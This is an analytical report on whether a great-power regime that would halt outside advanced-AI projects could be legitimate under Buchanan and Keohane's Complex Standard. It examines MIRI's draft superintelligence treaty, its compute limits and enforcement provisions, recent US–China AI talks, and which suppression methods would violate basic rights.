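# The Buchanan–Keohane standard of legitimacy applied to a great-power regime against outside AI projects

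## What legitimacy means and what kind of regime is being judged

Global governance institutions, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, make rules for many countries without amounting to a world government. They also impose consequences for breaking those rules, and they claim the authority to do both. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test, called the Complex Standard, for when that claim is sound.

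Some researchers who fear that very advanced AI could kill everyone want a few powers, in practice the United States and China, to stop building it and to stop everyone else from building it. A suppression regime is an arrangement by which a few powers detect and stop outside AI projects, whether through sanctions, sabotage, force or the withholding of chips. An outside AI project is an advanced one run by a state, firm or developer that does not belong to the regime and has no say in its rules. This report uses the Buchanan–Keohane standard to examine whether a suppression regime could ever have the right to do what it does, and whether that depends on how its founders design it.

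### The right to rule

The word "legitimate" has two meanings. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate are usually disagreeing about its normative legitimacy, which an opinion poll can't settle.

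Obedience is also distinct from legitimacy. A government might halt its AI programme to keep its access to American chips, or because it fears an airstrike. It would be acting from self-interest or under coercion, and neither motive shows that the regime is legitimate, or even that the government thinks so. Most of a suppression regime's tools work by penalising disobedience or threatening to, so near-universal compliance would be good evidence that the tools work but very poor evidence that the regime has a right to use them.

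A right to rule is also more than a justification for one act. Suppose a state learns that a laboratory abroad is days away from finishing a system that will probably escape human control, and it cuts the laboratory's power. Many people would call that justified, but the justification would depend entirely on how dangerous the system was, how good the evidence was, and what else the state could have tried. A regime makes a broader claim, because it sets a limit in advance, applies it to projects that nobody has shown to be dangerous, and expects developers to respect it even if they think it foolish. For Buchanan and Keohane, a dispute about legitimacy is partly about what an institution's agents may do and partly about whether the people it addresses should treat it as an authority.

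They explain the second part through content-independent reasons. A reason to follow a rule is content-independent if it holds whatever the person thinks of the rule itself. In their example, someone who joins a tennis club and agrees to keep its rules has a reason to wear white on court even if the dress code strikes them as silly. The reason comes from having agreed, so it would still apply if the club changed the dress code.

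A passer-by who never joined has no such reason to wear white. Outside AI projects are in the same position, which is the central difficulty in judging a suppression regime. But agreement is only one possible source of content-independent reasons. Buchanan and Keohane define an institution as legitimate if its agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to those rules have moral, content-independent reasons to follow them "and/or" not to interfere when others follow them. An outsider might therefore owe the regime non-interference without owing it obedience. For an outside AI project, though, the two are nearly the same, since the regime demands only that the project stop.

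Buchanan and Keohane also deliberately chose a fairly weak notion of authority. They note that philosophers writing about states usually assume a legitimate state may impose a moral obligation to obey all its rules, use coercion to secure compliance, and use coercion to keep rivals out of its domain. They reject this as too strong for global governance institutions, which generally do not wield coercive power or claim so much authority. A suppression regime would wield coercive power, since its work would consist almost entirely of forcing people to comply and shutting rivals out of a domain. A test meant for bodies like the WTO may therefore fit it badly, and passing that test may be weaker evidence of its legitimacy than it appears.

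Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires to demand that an institution be fully just before they support it, and the demand would be self-defeating because progress toward justice itself needs working institutions. An outsider therefore cannot prove a suppression regime illegitimate merely by showing that it distributes its burdens unfairly. The founders also need to show more than that the world needs some body to restrain AI if they are to establish their right to rule. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the parties must agree that this particular institution is worthy of support.

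### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed public model of such an institution comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to prevent its creation until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt.

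The draft mainly regulates computing power, because nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before it is trained. Training sets a model's internal parameters, and its scale can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that, by the draft's figures, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

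To enforce the ceiling, every party would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, inspected facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily produce a forbidden model. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward.

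The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and fall below the monitoring threshold. The draft bans work that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or more efficient to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips, but allows applied work such as medical diagnosis.

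An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, controls all this. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the treaty's technical body does. Amendments take effect once the council agrees on them. Other parties have no vote, but they may suggest changes, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. Even a monitored training run in Brazil, for example, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The draft allows for a larger council, and its authors expect other powerful states to bargain for seats, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two countries.

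No article in the draft explains how a state joins, who must approve it, or whether the council may turn it away. The omission stands out because the authors model much of their text on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is open to any state. They probably don't intend to exclude states, since they write that the coalition should grow to include as many countries as possible, and they leave many details to annexes and negotiators. But their intention to welcome new members doesn't give any state a right to join.

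The regime places substantial burdens on states that stay out. Under Article I, only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised; non-parties lose that access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties of AI chips or the machines that make them, and requires authorization even for sales of other advanced chips. Article X encourages parties to help one another spy on AI work in non-party countries.

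Article XII goes furthest, allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that any state or other actor, party or not, is working toward ASI in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. It may not serve territorial conquest or regime change, and the attacker must publicly state its reasons and the conditions for stopping. But a party needs no prior authorization, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If a finding of misuse requires consensus, as it seems to, either founder could block a finding against itself. Article XI lets parties, but not non-parties, complain about misuse.

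Under the draft's definitions, development that exceeds the training limits without the technical body's authorization "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Article XII also refers to non-parties violating these limits, which they never accepted. Together, these provisions mean that an outside state training an ordinary 2025-era model could expose itself to attack, whatever it was trying to build. The draft therefore claims authority over people who did not sign it.

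A state that leaves also remains constrained. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. During those months it must hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go further than those they could readily find in earlier treaties.

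They justify such severity by estimating that an American pause alone would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause with no global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The halt therefore has to apply to everyone, but not everyone has to be a member, and one of the team explains why in a post for MIRI.

The argument depends on how few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines that the most advanced ones require, and three companies make most of the memory. A coalition that controlled these suppliers could cut outsiders off from new chips while their old ones wore out or became obsolete. Because it would also monitor its own data centres, outsiders could not rent the forbidden computing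 power there. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. States that refused to join would face import bans on their AI services and, as a last resort, sabotage. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have some of their costs covered.

The post acknowledges that a handful of emigrating researchers could give an outside programme disproportionate strength, that members might move secret work offshore, and that outside progress on algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though the author thinks this would take a state short of computing power many years. The regime would also need more than two powers, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain that Washington and Beijing do not. "US–China regime" is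 therefore shorthand for a somewhat wider group.

As a claim about feasibility, this is plausible for as long as frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips, but it does not establish a right to rule. If anything, it makes the question of legitimacy more pressing, because the better the chokepoints work, the less the coalition needs any outsider's agreement.

### The closed pact and the open coalition

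The MIRI draft is one design among many, and judging it alone would not show which of its features led to the verdict. Comparing it with two simpler designs makes those features easier to identify.

In the closed pact, two powers agree privately to stop outside AI projects and exempt their own. Outsiders learn what the limits are when their projects are stopped, and there is no procedure for joining the pact.

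In the open coalition, the founders accept the limits they enforce, publish the rules and let any state join. It is still a suppression regime, because it stops the projects of those who decline to join. Its openness also doesn't determine who makes the decisions. A state might be free to join a coalition in which two members hold all the votes, as under the MIRI draft.

Both designs are illustrations, not forecasts of what Washington and Beijing would sign, and a real agreement would almost certainly mix the two. The MIRI draft already mixes them. Its founders would halt their own frontier training and bind themselves in a written treaty, as in the open coalition, but its two-seat council and lack of an accession clause leave room for a more closed regime.

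### Where things stand in late 2026

No suppression regime exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for the one they propose is absent. Some of the tools are already in use, but separately. The United States restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, and one of the main targets is China, which would co-found the proposed regime.

The two governments do have an agreement to talk. On 20 September 2026 their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), and Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. According to the seventh item on the Chinese list of results, carried in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides set up a China–U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits,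 with the next exchange in November 2026. They also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House fact sheet is nearly the same as the Chinese text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither AI passage mentions third countries, enforcement or limits on training.

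As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to cover the safety of advanced AI and wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. It added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The "next exchange" in the fact sheet may have meant the leaders' own November meeting, as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted it.

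Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

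Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path to their agreement and beyond. The second stage includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. Binding limits and any power over outsiders begin only in the fourth.

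## What the Buchanan–Keohane standard requires and why

### Why people need a shared standard

Buchanan and Keohane base their test of legitimacy on what people use judgments of legitimacy for. Bodies like the WTO are valuable because they help states coordinate by setting common rules, making promises credible and settling disputes peacefully. They can do this only if many actors support them, or at least don't obstruct them, but those actors usually disagree about what the institution should look like. Every government might prefer any of five possible trade bodies to none, yet still hold out for its own favourite. So before an institution can help them coordinate, they have to solve another coordination problem by agreeing on which institution to support.

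Some rules never raise this problem. Once a country has settled on driving on the left, nearly everyone gains by keeping left, and hardly anyone had a moral stake in the choice of side. A limit on AI training does raise it, because even if several ceilings would each be better than none, a given ceiling would affect a country with leading laboratories quite differently from one hoping to build its first. Both would also care a great deal about who inspects.

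Self-interest can generate some of the support an institution needs, but Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for wanting moral support as well. First, people respond to moral considerations. For example, they care whether a clean-air regime shares its costs fairly as well as whether it cleans the air. Second, moral commitment may last longer, because interests change and threats lose credibility. Durable support matters for a suppression regime because it would depend on the handful of countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines from outsiders only because of US pressure, the ban would last about as long as US leverage did.

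This purpose limits how much the standard can require. It can't require full justice, because people disagree too much about what justice is. But it must require more than mutual benefit, which only means that everyone is better off than they would be with no institution. An AI regime that saved humanity from extinction and reserved all the profits of AI for its two founders would benefit everyone, but most people would still think the founders had done something wrong.

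If an institution is legitimate but flawed, its critics should try to reform it, and they owe its officials a certain impersonal respect while they do. If it is illegitimate, they may reasonably try to replace it or do without it.

### Three rival standards

Under the traditional state-consent view in international law, an institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by agreement through the recognised legal procedures. Whether a suppression regime was legitimate would then depend largely on whose consent counted. A closed pact might qualify if only its founders had to agree, but if every state had to agree, a single holdout could make even the most open coalition illegitimate.

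Buchanan and Keohane reject this view because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such governments are illegitimate, so they have no legitimacy to pass on by signing a treaty. Requiring every state's consent could be defended as a way to protect weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane reply that it would also give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. They add that weak states form the majority in multilateral bodies and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside one.

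The political theorist Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks this argument is too quick. He argues that requiring an institution to respect a state's refusal is a real moral constraint, one historically meant to protect weaker states from domination by the strongest. Whether weak states do better inside institutions is disputed, and many institutions don't represent them equally. His objection is especially strong against the MIRI draft. Only the two founders would begin with votes, so weak states would gain no voting power from their numbers, and Buchanan and Keohane's reassurance would not apply.

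Restricting the test to the consent of democratic states makes it more plausible, but Buchanan and Keohane still deny that such consent is sufficient. A weak democracy that joins the WTO hardly does so voluntarily, given what it would lose by staying out. Voters in a democracy have little influence over most of what their officials do, and a global body adds more layers of delegation between voters and decisions. Many of the people affected live in countries that aren't democracies. Since democracies tend to be richer, a rule that made their consent decisive could work against the world's poorest people.

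Buchanan and Keohane nevertheless keep democratic consent as a presumption, so an institution is probably illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. Not every democracy has to agree. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, and a democracy waging an unjust war couldn't discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars just by objecting to it.

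Karlsson Schaffer asks why an institution should need consent if consent is often involuntary and voters' control over it is often nominal. He also notes that the test gives no rule for weighing India against Iceland, or for deciding what follows when democracies disagree. The objection about weights is fair, but the first objection has an answer, though Buchanan and Keohane don't give it. A state's refusal despite pressure is good evidence that it objects to an institution, even though agreement under pressure is weak evidence that it endorses one. Requiring consent can therefore help identify bad institutions, even when obtaining it is little proof that an institution is good.

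The remaining rival is global democracy, under which an institution would be legitimate only if everyone had an equal say in how it operates. The world has no political structure through which people could exercise such control, no global public in the habit of discussing common problems, and no consensus that it needs a government of any kind. A democracy worth having also depends on a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials. A federation of existing states wouldn't solve the problem, since many of those states are themselves illegitimate.

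A standard that no feasible institution can meet is also of little use to critics. *Governance and Legitimacy* (Keohane 2007), a lecture that adapts the 2006 argument to countries with weak governments, argues that very demanding democratic standards give people no way to distinguish between existing institutions or to press for improvements. The open coalition, the closed pact and the Security Council would all fail a standard of global democracy.

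### The six desiderata

Buchanan and Keohane derive six desiderata, or specifications for a better standard, from these arguments and from their account of what legitimacy judgments are for.

1. It must give people a reasonable public basis for coordinating their support, on moral grounds they can share while disagreeing about justice.
2. It must keep legitimacy distinct from justice without letting extremely unjust institutions count as legitimate.
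3. It must treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary, but not as sufficient.
4. It must promote the main values behind the demand for democracy, without making authorisation by a global democracy a requirement.
5. It must allow for the fact that an institution's goals, and not only its methods, may and should change.
6. It must deal with the discretion of unelected officials and with the tendency of democracies to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners.

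The democratic values in the fourth item are equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests, collective decision-making through principled deliberation, and respect for people as beings guided by reasons. The fifth item fits AI well because founders might create a regime to halt all large training runs and find, after a decade of safety research, that it should now supervise them instead. As for the sixth, American voters can punish their government if a halt hurts them, but they have little reason to punish it for harm to people in Nigeria, who have no vote in American elections.

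Karlsson Schaffer remarks that the desiderata look tailored to the standard they are meant to test. That is plainly true of the third, which builds part of the standard into the test. The list is better read as a summary of what the arguments against rival standards have established than as independent support for this one.

### The three elements of the Complex Standard

The standard itself has three elements:

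- **Democratic consent.** The institution enjoys the ongoing consent of democratic states.
- **Substantive criteria.** It satisfies minimal moral acceptability (it doesn't persist in serious injustice), comparative benefit (it provides goods that no feasible and acceptable alternative would provide significantly better) and institutional integrity (its conduct doesn't depart egregiously from its own procedures and major goals).
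- **Epistemic virtues.** It produces and shares the information that people need to judge whether it meets those criteria, and it lets outsiders contest and help revise its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

Consent and the substantive criteria are presumptive requirements for legitimacy, so exceptional circumstances can override them. The more fully an institution meets the criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

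Buchanan and Keohane's three substantive criteria are moral acceptability, benefit and integrity. They arrive at accountability to outsiders separately, by asking what those criteria leave unsolved. A common summary obscures this by putting all four in a single list.

One difficulty is factual, since outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria when insiders hold the evidence. If a suppression regime secretly sabotaged a laboratory, only its own intelligence agencies might know whether the laboratory had been dangerous. The other difficulty is moral, since people disagree about what an institution owes beyond the bare minimum, and many are unsure. In a state, elections offer a way to manage such disagreement while treating citizens as equals. There are no such elections at the global level, and no settled view of how to divide responsibility for justice among states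 and institutions.

Buchanan and Keohane respond to both difficulties by including the conditions for informed argument in the standard. An institution must publish the information critics need and publicly justify its more controversial policies. It also needs broad accountability, meaning that outsiders can challenge and revise the standards used to judge it, who applies them, and whose interests count. Ordinary accountability would be too weak, because an institution can be fully accountable to the wrong people. For example, the suppression regime's officials might answer to Washington and Beijing for everything they did, but not to the people whose laboratories they had closed.

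Secrecy matters more in the 2006 argument than it would on a list of independent tests, because it also weakens outsiders' grounds for believing that a regime meets the other criteria. If an institution persistently withholds the information needed to assess it, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. The institution also can't satisfy this part of the standard by itself. It needs external epistemic actors, the people and groups outside it who gather, check and interpret information about what it does in order to influence it. Buchanan and Keohane call their conception "ecological" for this reason.

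Keohane's 2007 version is closer to a flat list of four criteria. He describes minimal moral acceptability and comparative benefit as indispensable and the other two as more a matter of degree. But accountability and transparency still come under the fourth criterion, epistemic quality, and democratic consent isn't a separate criterion. He was writing about places without strong governments or genuine democratic publics, where few institutions could have met a consent requirement.

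Karlsson Schaffer makes a more fundamental criticism of the epistemic virtues. He argues that Buchanan and Keohane repeatedly describe political conflict as a lack of knowledge, so more information looks like the cure. People who know all the facts can still want different things, and eventually somebody has to decide. He adds that accountability requires the power to punish as well as good discussion.

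The point about punishment is partly unfair, since the 2006 definition of accountability includes the ability to impose sanctions, and Buchanan and Keohane think legislatures are best placed to impose them. The broader criticism is stronger. Publishing evidence about whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could escape human control would narrow the dispute over that question. But India and the United States might agree entirely about the danger and still disagree about which of them should give up more to avoid it. The epistemic virtues would let India make its case with good information, but they wouldn't give it a vote.

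### From "beneficial" to "a right to rule"

At the end of their article, Buchanan and Keohane explain why an institution that meets all these conditions has a right to rule. Their argument, in steps, is as follows.

1. An institution that satisfies comparative benefit provides goods that people could not readily obtain without it.
2. It can provide those goods reliably only if the relevant agents coordinate.
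3. They can coordinate without excessive cost only if they regard the institution's rules as presumptively binding. That is, they must treat the fact that the institution issued a rule as a content-independent reason to comply.
4. The institution's usefulness also gives individuals generally a content-independent reason not to interfere with it.
5. If the institution is minimally morally acceptable, this rules out the more serious moral objections that might otherwise defeat these reasons.
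6. Meeting the remaining conditions supplies further moral reasons to support the institution or leave it alone. Among the most important is that its epistemic virtues allow it to improve and allow people to develop more demanding standards for it.
7. Therefore an institution that meets the Complex Standard has a right to rule, and is not merely beneficial.

The third step needs another premise. It shows that the institution works more efficiently if people regard its rules as binding, which is a reason to hope that they will, but it doesn't show that they would be correct. Similarly, a placebo may work better on a patient who believes in it, but that doesn't make the belief true. The missing premise may be that people have a moral reason to help sustain an institution that provides an important good, if nothing else would provide it and the institution uses acceptable means. Many people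 would accept that, and Buchanan and Keohane seem to rely on something like it without stating it.

Karlsson Schaffer objects to the fourth step by spelling out who is involved. The institution provides *states* with goods and needs coordination among *states*, but the conclusion is that *individuals* should not interfere. He asks why a benefit to governments should give a private person a reason not to interfere. For example, a body that curbs irregular migration might benefit the governments at both ends of the route while harming the migrants.

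An AI halt is less exposed to this objection than most institutions. If advanced AI could kill everyone, preventing it benefits every living person directly, whether or not it benefits governments. The burdens would still be uneven, and would fall heavily on people whose countries never agreed to them. Much therefore depends on the size of the risk. Nearly everyone gains on balance if the risk of extinction is substantial, but if it is one in a million, some people bear these burdens for very little benefit.

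A more basic objection is that benefiting people does not by itself give a regime authority over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the philosopher John Simmons's view that a state is morally justified if having it is better than having none, but that its right to impose obligations on a particular person depends on that person's actual consent. By analogy, a suppression regime could greatly benefit the world and still have no authority over a laboratory in a country that never joined.

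Buchanan and Keohane can resist part of this because their claim is weaker than the one Simmons rejects. He is concerned with a duty to obey, whereas they say only that people have moral reasons to comply or not to interfere, and some reasons of that kind don't depend on consent. Suppose a village is building a flood wall. A villager who wasn't consulted still has good reason not to pull stones out of it, even if they would have preferred a different route, because the wall protects everyone.

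Suppose the builders want to run the wall through the villager's house. The villager's reason not to damage the wall doesn't by itself entitle the builders to demolish the house. They might be entitled to if the flood were close enough and no other route would work, but they would need a further argument.

The seven steps largely omit that further argument. A right to rule concerns both what an institution's agents may do and what reasons people have to comply or not to interfere, and nearly all the premises are about those reasons. The fifth bears on what the agents may do, but only by removing serious objections. The omission matters little for the WTO, where the usual penalty is trade retaliation between members who chose to join. A regime that seized chips or bombed data centres in countries that had refused to join would depend chiefly on whether its agents may do such things, which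 the argument barely addresses.

Some later remarks suggest why the gap is easy to miss. Keohane says he is inclined not to apply his criteria too strictly to global institutions, partly because the alternative is often discord and partly because these institutions never commit massive human rights violations themselves. They are more likely to stand by while others do, as in Rwanda. In comments published with the lecture, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf adds that global bodies are "secondary governments", which act through national ones and so may not need to meet equally strict requirements. But he would judge humanitarian intervention by the standards for ordinary governments. A regime that attacked laboratories abroad would look much more like humanitarian intervention than like the WTO.

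Joseph Raz offers another way to base authority on benefit without requiring consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, one party normally has authority over others if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by relying on their own judgment. A developer already has an overwhelming reason not to build something that kills everyone. If competition leads developers to underrate that danger, and inspectors who can see many projects judge it more accurately, the inspectors' limits could bind a developer who never accepted them.

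This would supply what the third step lacks, but only for limits that match the danger. The founders of a closed pact exempt their own projects, so outsiders have an obvious reason to suspect that the limits are meant to protect the founders' lead. An open coalition whose founders halt their own work gives outsiders much better grounds for trusting its judgment. Even then, passing Raz's test would give the coalition authority over developers but would not settle which punishments it could use against those who ignored it.

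The inference from "beneficial" to "has a right to rule" is reasonably secure, with an added premise, if that right means only that people should leave a good institution alone, but it is weak if the institution may also coerce those who never joined.

### The metacoordination view

Buchanan's idea of legitimacy has changed. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, treated it as being morally justified in wielding political power, whether or not anyone had a duty to obey. The 2006 article added the requirement about other people's reasons. Buchanan proposed the metacoordination view, a theory for institutions of every kind, in the book *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013) and again in a 2018 essay.

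*Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (Maffettone and Ulas 2019) explains the theory and largely endorses it. The theory starts from the observation that philosophers have modelled legitimacy on the state, as the phrase "the right to rule" reflects. Many institutions don't rule the way states do, and some only make recommendations. Legitimate institutions share a standing that earns them a certain kind of respect, which they need to do their work without excessive burdens. People therefore have to converge on public standards that an institution must meet before they grant it this standing. Buchanan calls this the metacoordination problem, because people must coordinate on standards for institutions that themselves coordinate people.

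Much of this was already present in 2006. One change is that legitimacy has become a standing that calls for different responses from different people. In *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, Buchanan (2017) says that the people a legitimate institution addresses should at least treat its directives as content-independent reasons for acting. For everyone else, it may be enough to refrain from interfering and to treat the institution's agents with respect. An ordinary citizen of a non-member state might fall into this wider group, but an outside AI project would not, since the regime's rules are aimed at it.

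Buchanan also explains why institutions need moral support. If an institution relied only on threats, people would have to grant it an unacceptable amount of power, and if it relied only on self-interest, its demands would have to match exactly what every individual wanted, which never happens. The problem with threats applies directly to a suppression regime, because the fewer people who think it deserves respect, the more surveillance and force it needs to stop the same number of projects, and the harder it becomes to justify giving anyone that much power.

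The larger change is in where the criteria come from. In 2006, Buchanan and Keohane proposed and defended a list. On the metacoordination view, as Maffettone and Ulas read it, no determinate set of criteria applies to a given institution until people have converged on one through a social process. Philosophers can advise on how that process should go, but they can't settle its outcome for everyone. A convergence counts only if people reach it in a morally defensible way, so the view isn't a return to sociological legitimacy.

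Maffettone and Ulas point out that Buchanan doesn't specify who takes part in the process or which moral limits govern it. The participants could be states, individuals, activist groups or some mixture. The limits could require participants to exchange only moral reasons and aim at consensus, or they could be loose enough for widespread acquiescence to suffice. Maffettone and Ulas propose that the answers should vary with the political context, including how critical the situation is and whether the institution already exists. If the regime's founders thought superintelligence was a year away, they would probably argue that there was no time to consult everyone.

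Two minimum requirements hold in every context. A legitimate institution must respect basic human rights, and people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. The second requirement, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, would be hard for a suppression regime to meet. If Brazil endorsed the founders' criteria because it would otherwise lose its supply of AI chips, its endorsement would make the regime easier to run but no more legitimate. A regime that controlled the whole chip supply would have trouble showing that its power hadn't produced any endorsement it received, unless it secured agreement on the criteria before it acquired that power.

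The theory also makes it hard to judge institutions that don't exist yet. If there are no criteria until people converge on them, an unbuilt suppression regime has none to meet or fail. Maffettone and Ulas suggest solving this by treating Buchanan's general criteria as proposals that participants may adopt or reject within the minimum requirements. This suits the Complex Standard, since Buchanan and Keohane offered it only "for the time being" and said it could work only with broad agreement on its main conditions. The standard can still guide a judgment about the regime, as the best-developed proposal for what people should converge on.

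The 2006 standard's requirement to respect basic human rights is non-negotiable. Buchanan still holds that no institution is legitimate unless it refrains from violating these rights, and that states have the additional task of promoting and protecting them. An AI regime would have to find ways to stop other people's projects without violating basic human rights, though it wouldn't have to become a human rights organisation.

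## Minimal moral acceptability: which methods of suppression violate basic rights

Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice. The condition mainly concerns human rights, and Buchanan and Keohane count only the least controversial ones. A suppression regime could therefore be harsh and widely resented and still meet the condition. Whether it does depends largely on how it stops outside projects.

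### Basic interests and the undisputed rights

Buchanan and Keohane's account of human rights builds on Joseph Raz's idea that rights are sets of duties and entitlements that protect people's interests. Anyone who claims that something is a right must identify the interest it protects, show that this interest matters enough to impose duties on others, explain why they owe those duties to the right-holder, and show that fulfilling the duties would significantly protect the interest. Human rights give especially important protection to basic human interests against the "standard threats" of the time.

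The interest in not being killed is clearly important enough to impose duties on other people, but a developer's interest in training the largest possible model is probably not important enough to oblige everyone else to permit the training.

The standard threats that basic rights protect against change over time. People have always had an interest in physical security, but once a state has police and courts, which can themselves hurt people, protecting that interest also requires due process. Cloud computing may be having a similar effect, since an attack on servers is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals and banks run on them. Advanced AI could also become a standard threat, in which case the right to physical security would support restraints on AI developers as well as on the regime.

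People who hold this view of human rights disagree about the full list, but according to Buchanan and Keohane they agree on at least the rights to physical security, subsistence and liberty. Liberty here means at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately keep the list short, and they expect institutions to meet higher standards as people come to agree on more rights.

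Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in violating basic rights, so a single wrongful act does not destroy its right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane don't say how many violations amount to persistence. Counting incidents would be a poor test, because a regime that had carried out one strike would pass even if its rules guaranteed that the next would be just as bad. It makes more sense to say that a regime persists if it keeps a policy, or leaves in place harm it could undo, once it knows or should know that its conduct violates rights.

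### From chip embargoes to airstrikes

Refusing to sell AI chips usually violates none of the three rights. It harms would-be developers and their customers, but nobody has a basic right to buy an Nvidia processor. A broader embargo could violate basic rights. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also restricts sales of "advanced" chips to non-parties, and it defines these as chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That covers many ordinary chips, including those in phones, so a regime that routinely refused authorization could damage a country's hospitals or food supply. The UN faced a similar problem with its sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, and it let Iraq sell oil to buy food partly to prevent malnutrition. If an AI embargo unexpectedly threatened people's subsistence, the founders could keep the wrong isolated by granting exemptions as soon as they learned of it.

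Cutting off cloud access is more dangerous because people already depend on the service. It could harm patients and wage earners as well as developers, threatening physical security and subsistence. A coalition could avoid most of this harm by blocking only training. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower connections could prevent training while leaving ordinary services available. If the founders knew this and still disconnected whole countries because it was simpler, they would be persisting in an avoidable wrong.

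A research ban restricts what individuals may do, so the right at stake is liberty. The ban in the MIRI draft covers teaching and publishing as well as experiments, but it doesn't violate liberty in the narrow sense, because it forces nobody into an occupation. A researcher who may not improve training algorithms can still take almost any other job, including one in applied AI. Many people would object that the ban violates freedom of expression, which Buchanan and Keohane count among the conditions for democracy but don't include in the three rights on their undisputed list.

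Enforcement could violate even those three. Scher and colleagues want penalties to be proportionate but write that they "may need to be severe", and in a footnote they suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Due process matters if researchers can go to prison. Yet in an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, before the Executive Council approved the change. A state that jailed someone for work that had been legal the week before would be violating a basic right. It would be a persistent injustice if the state kept punishing people under rules they had no chance to learn, though a single case might be a prosecutor's mistake.

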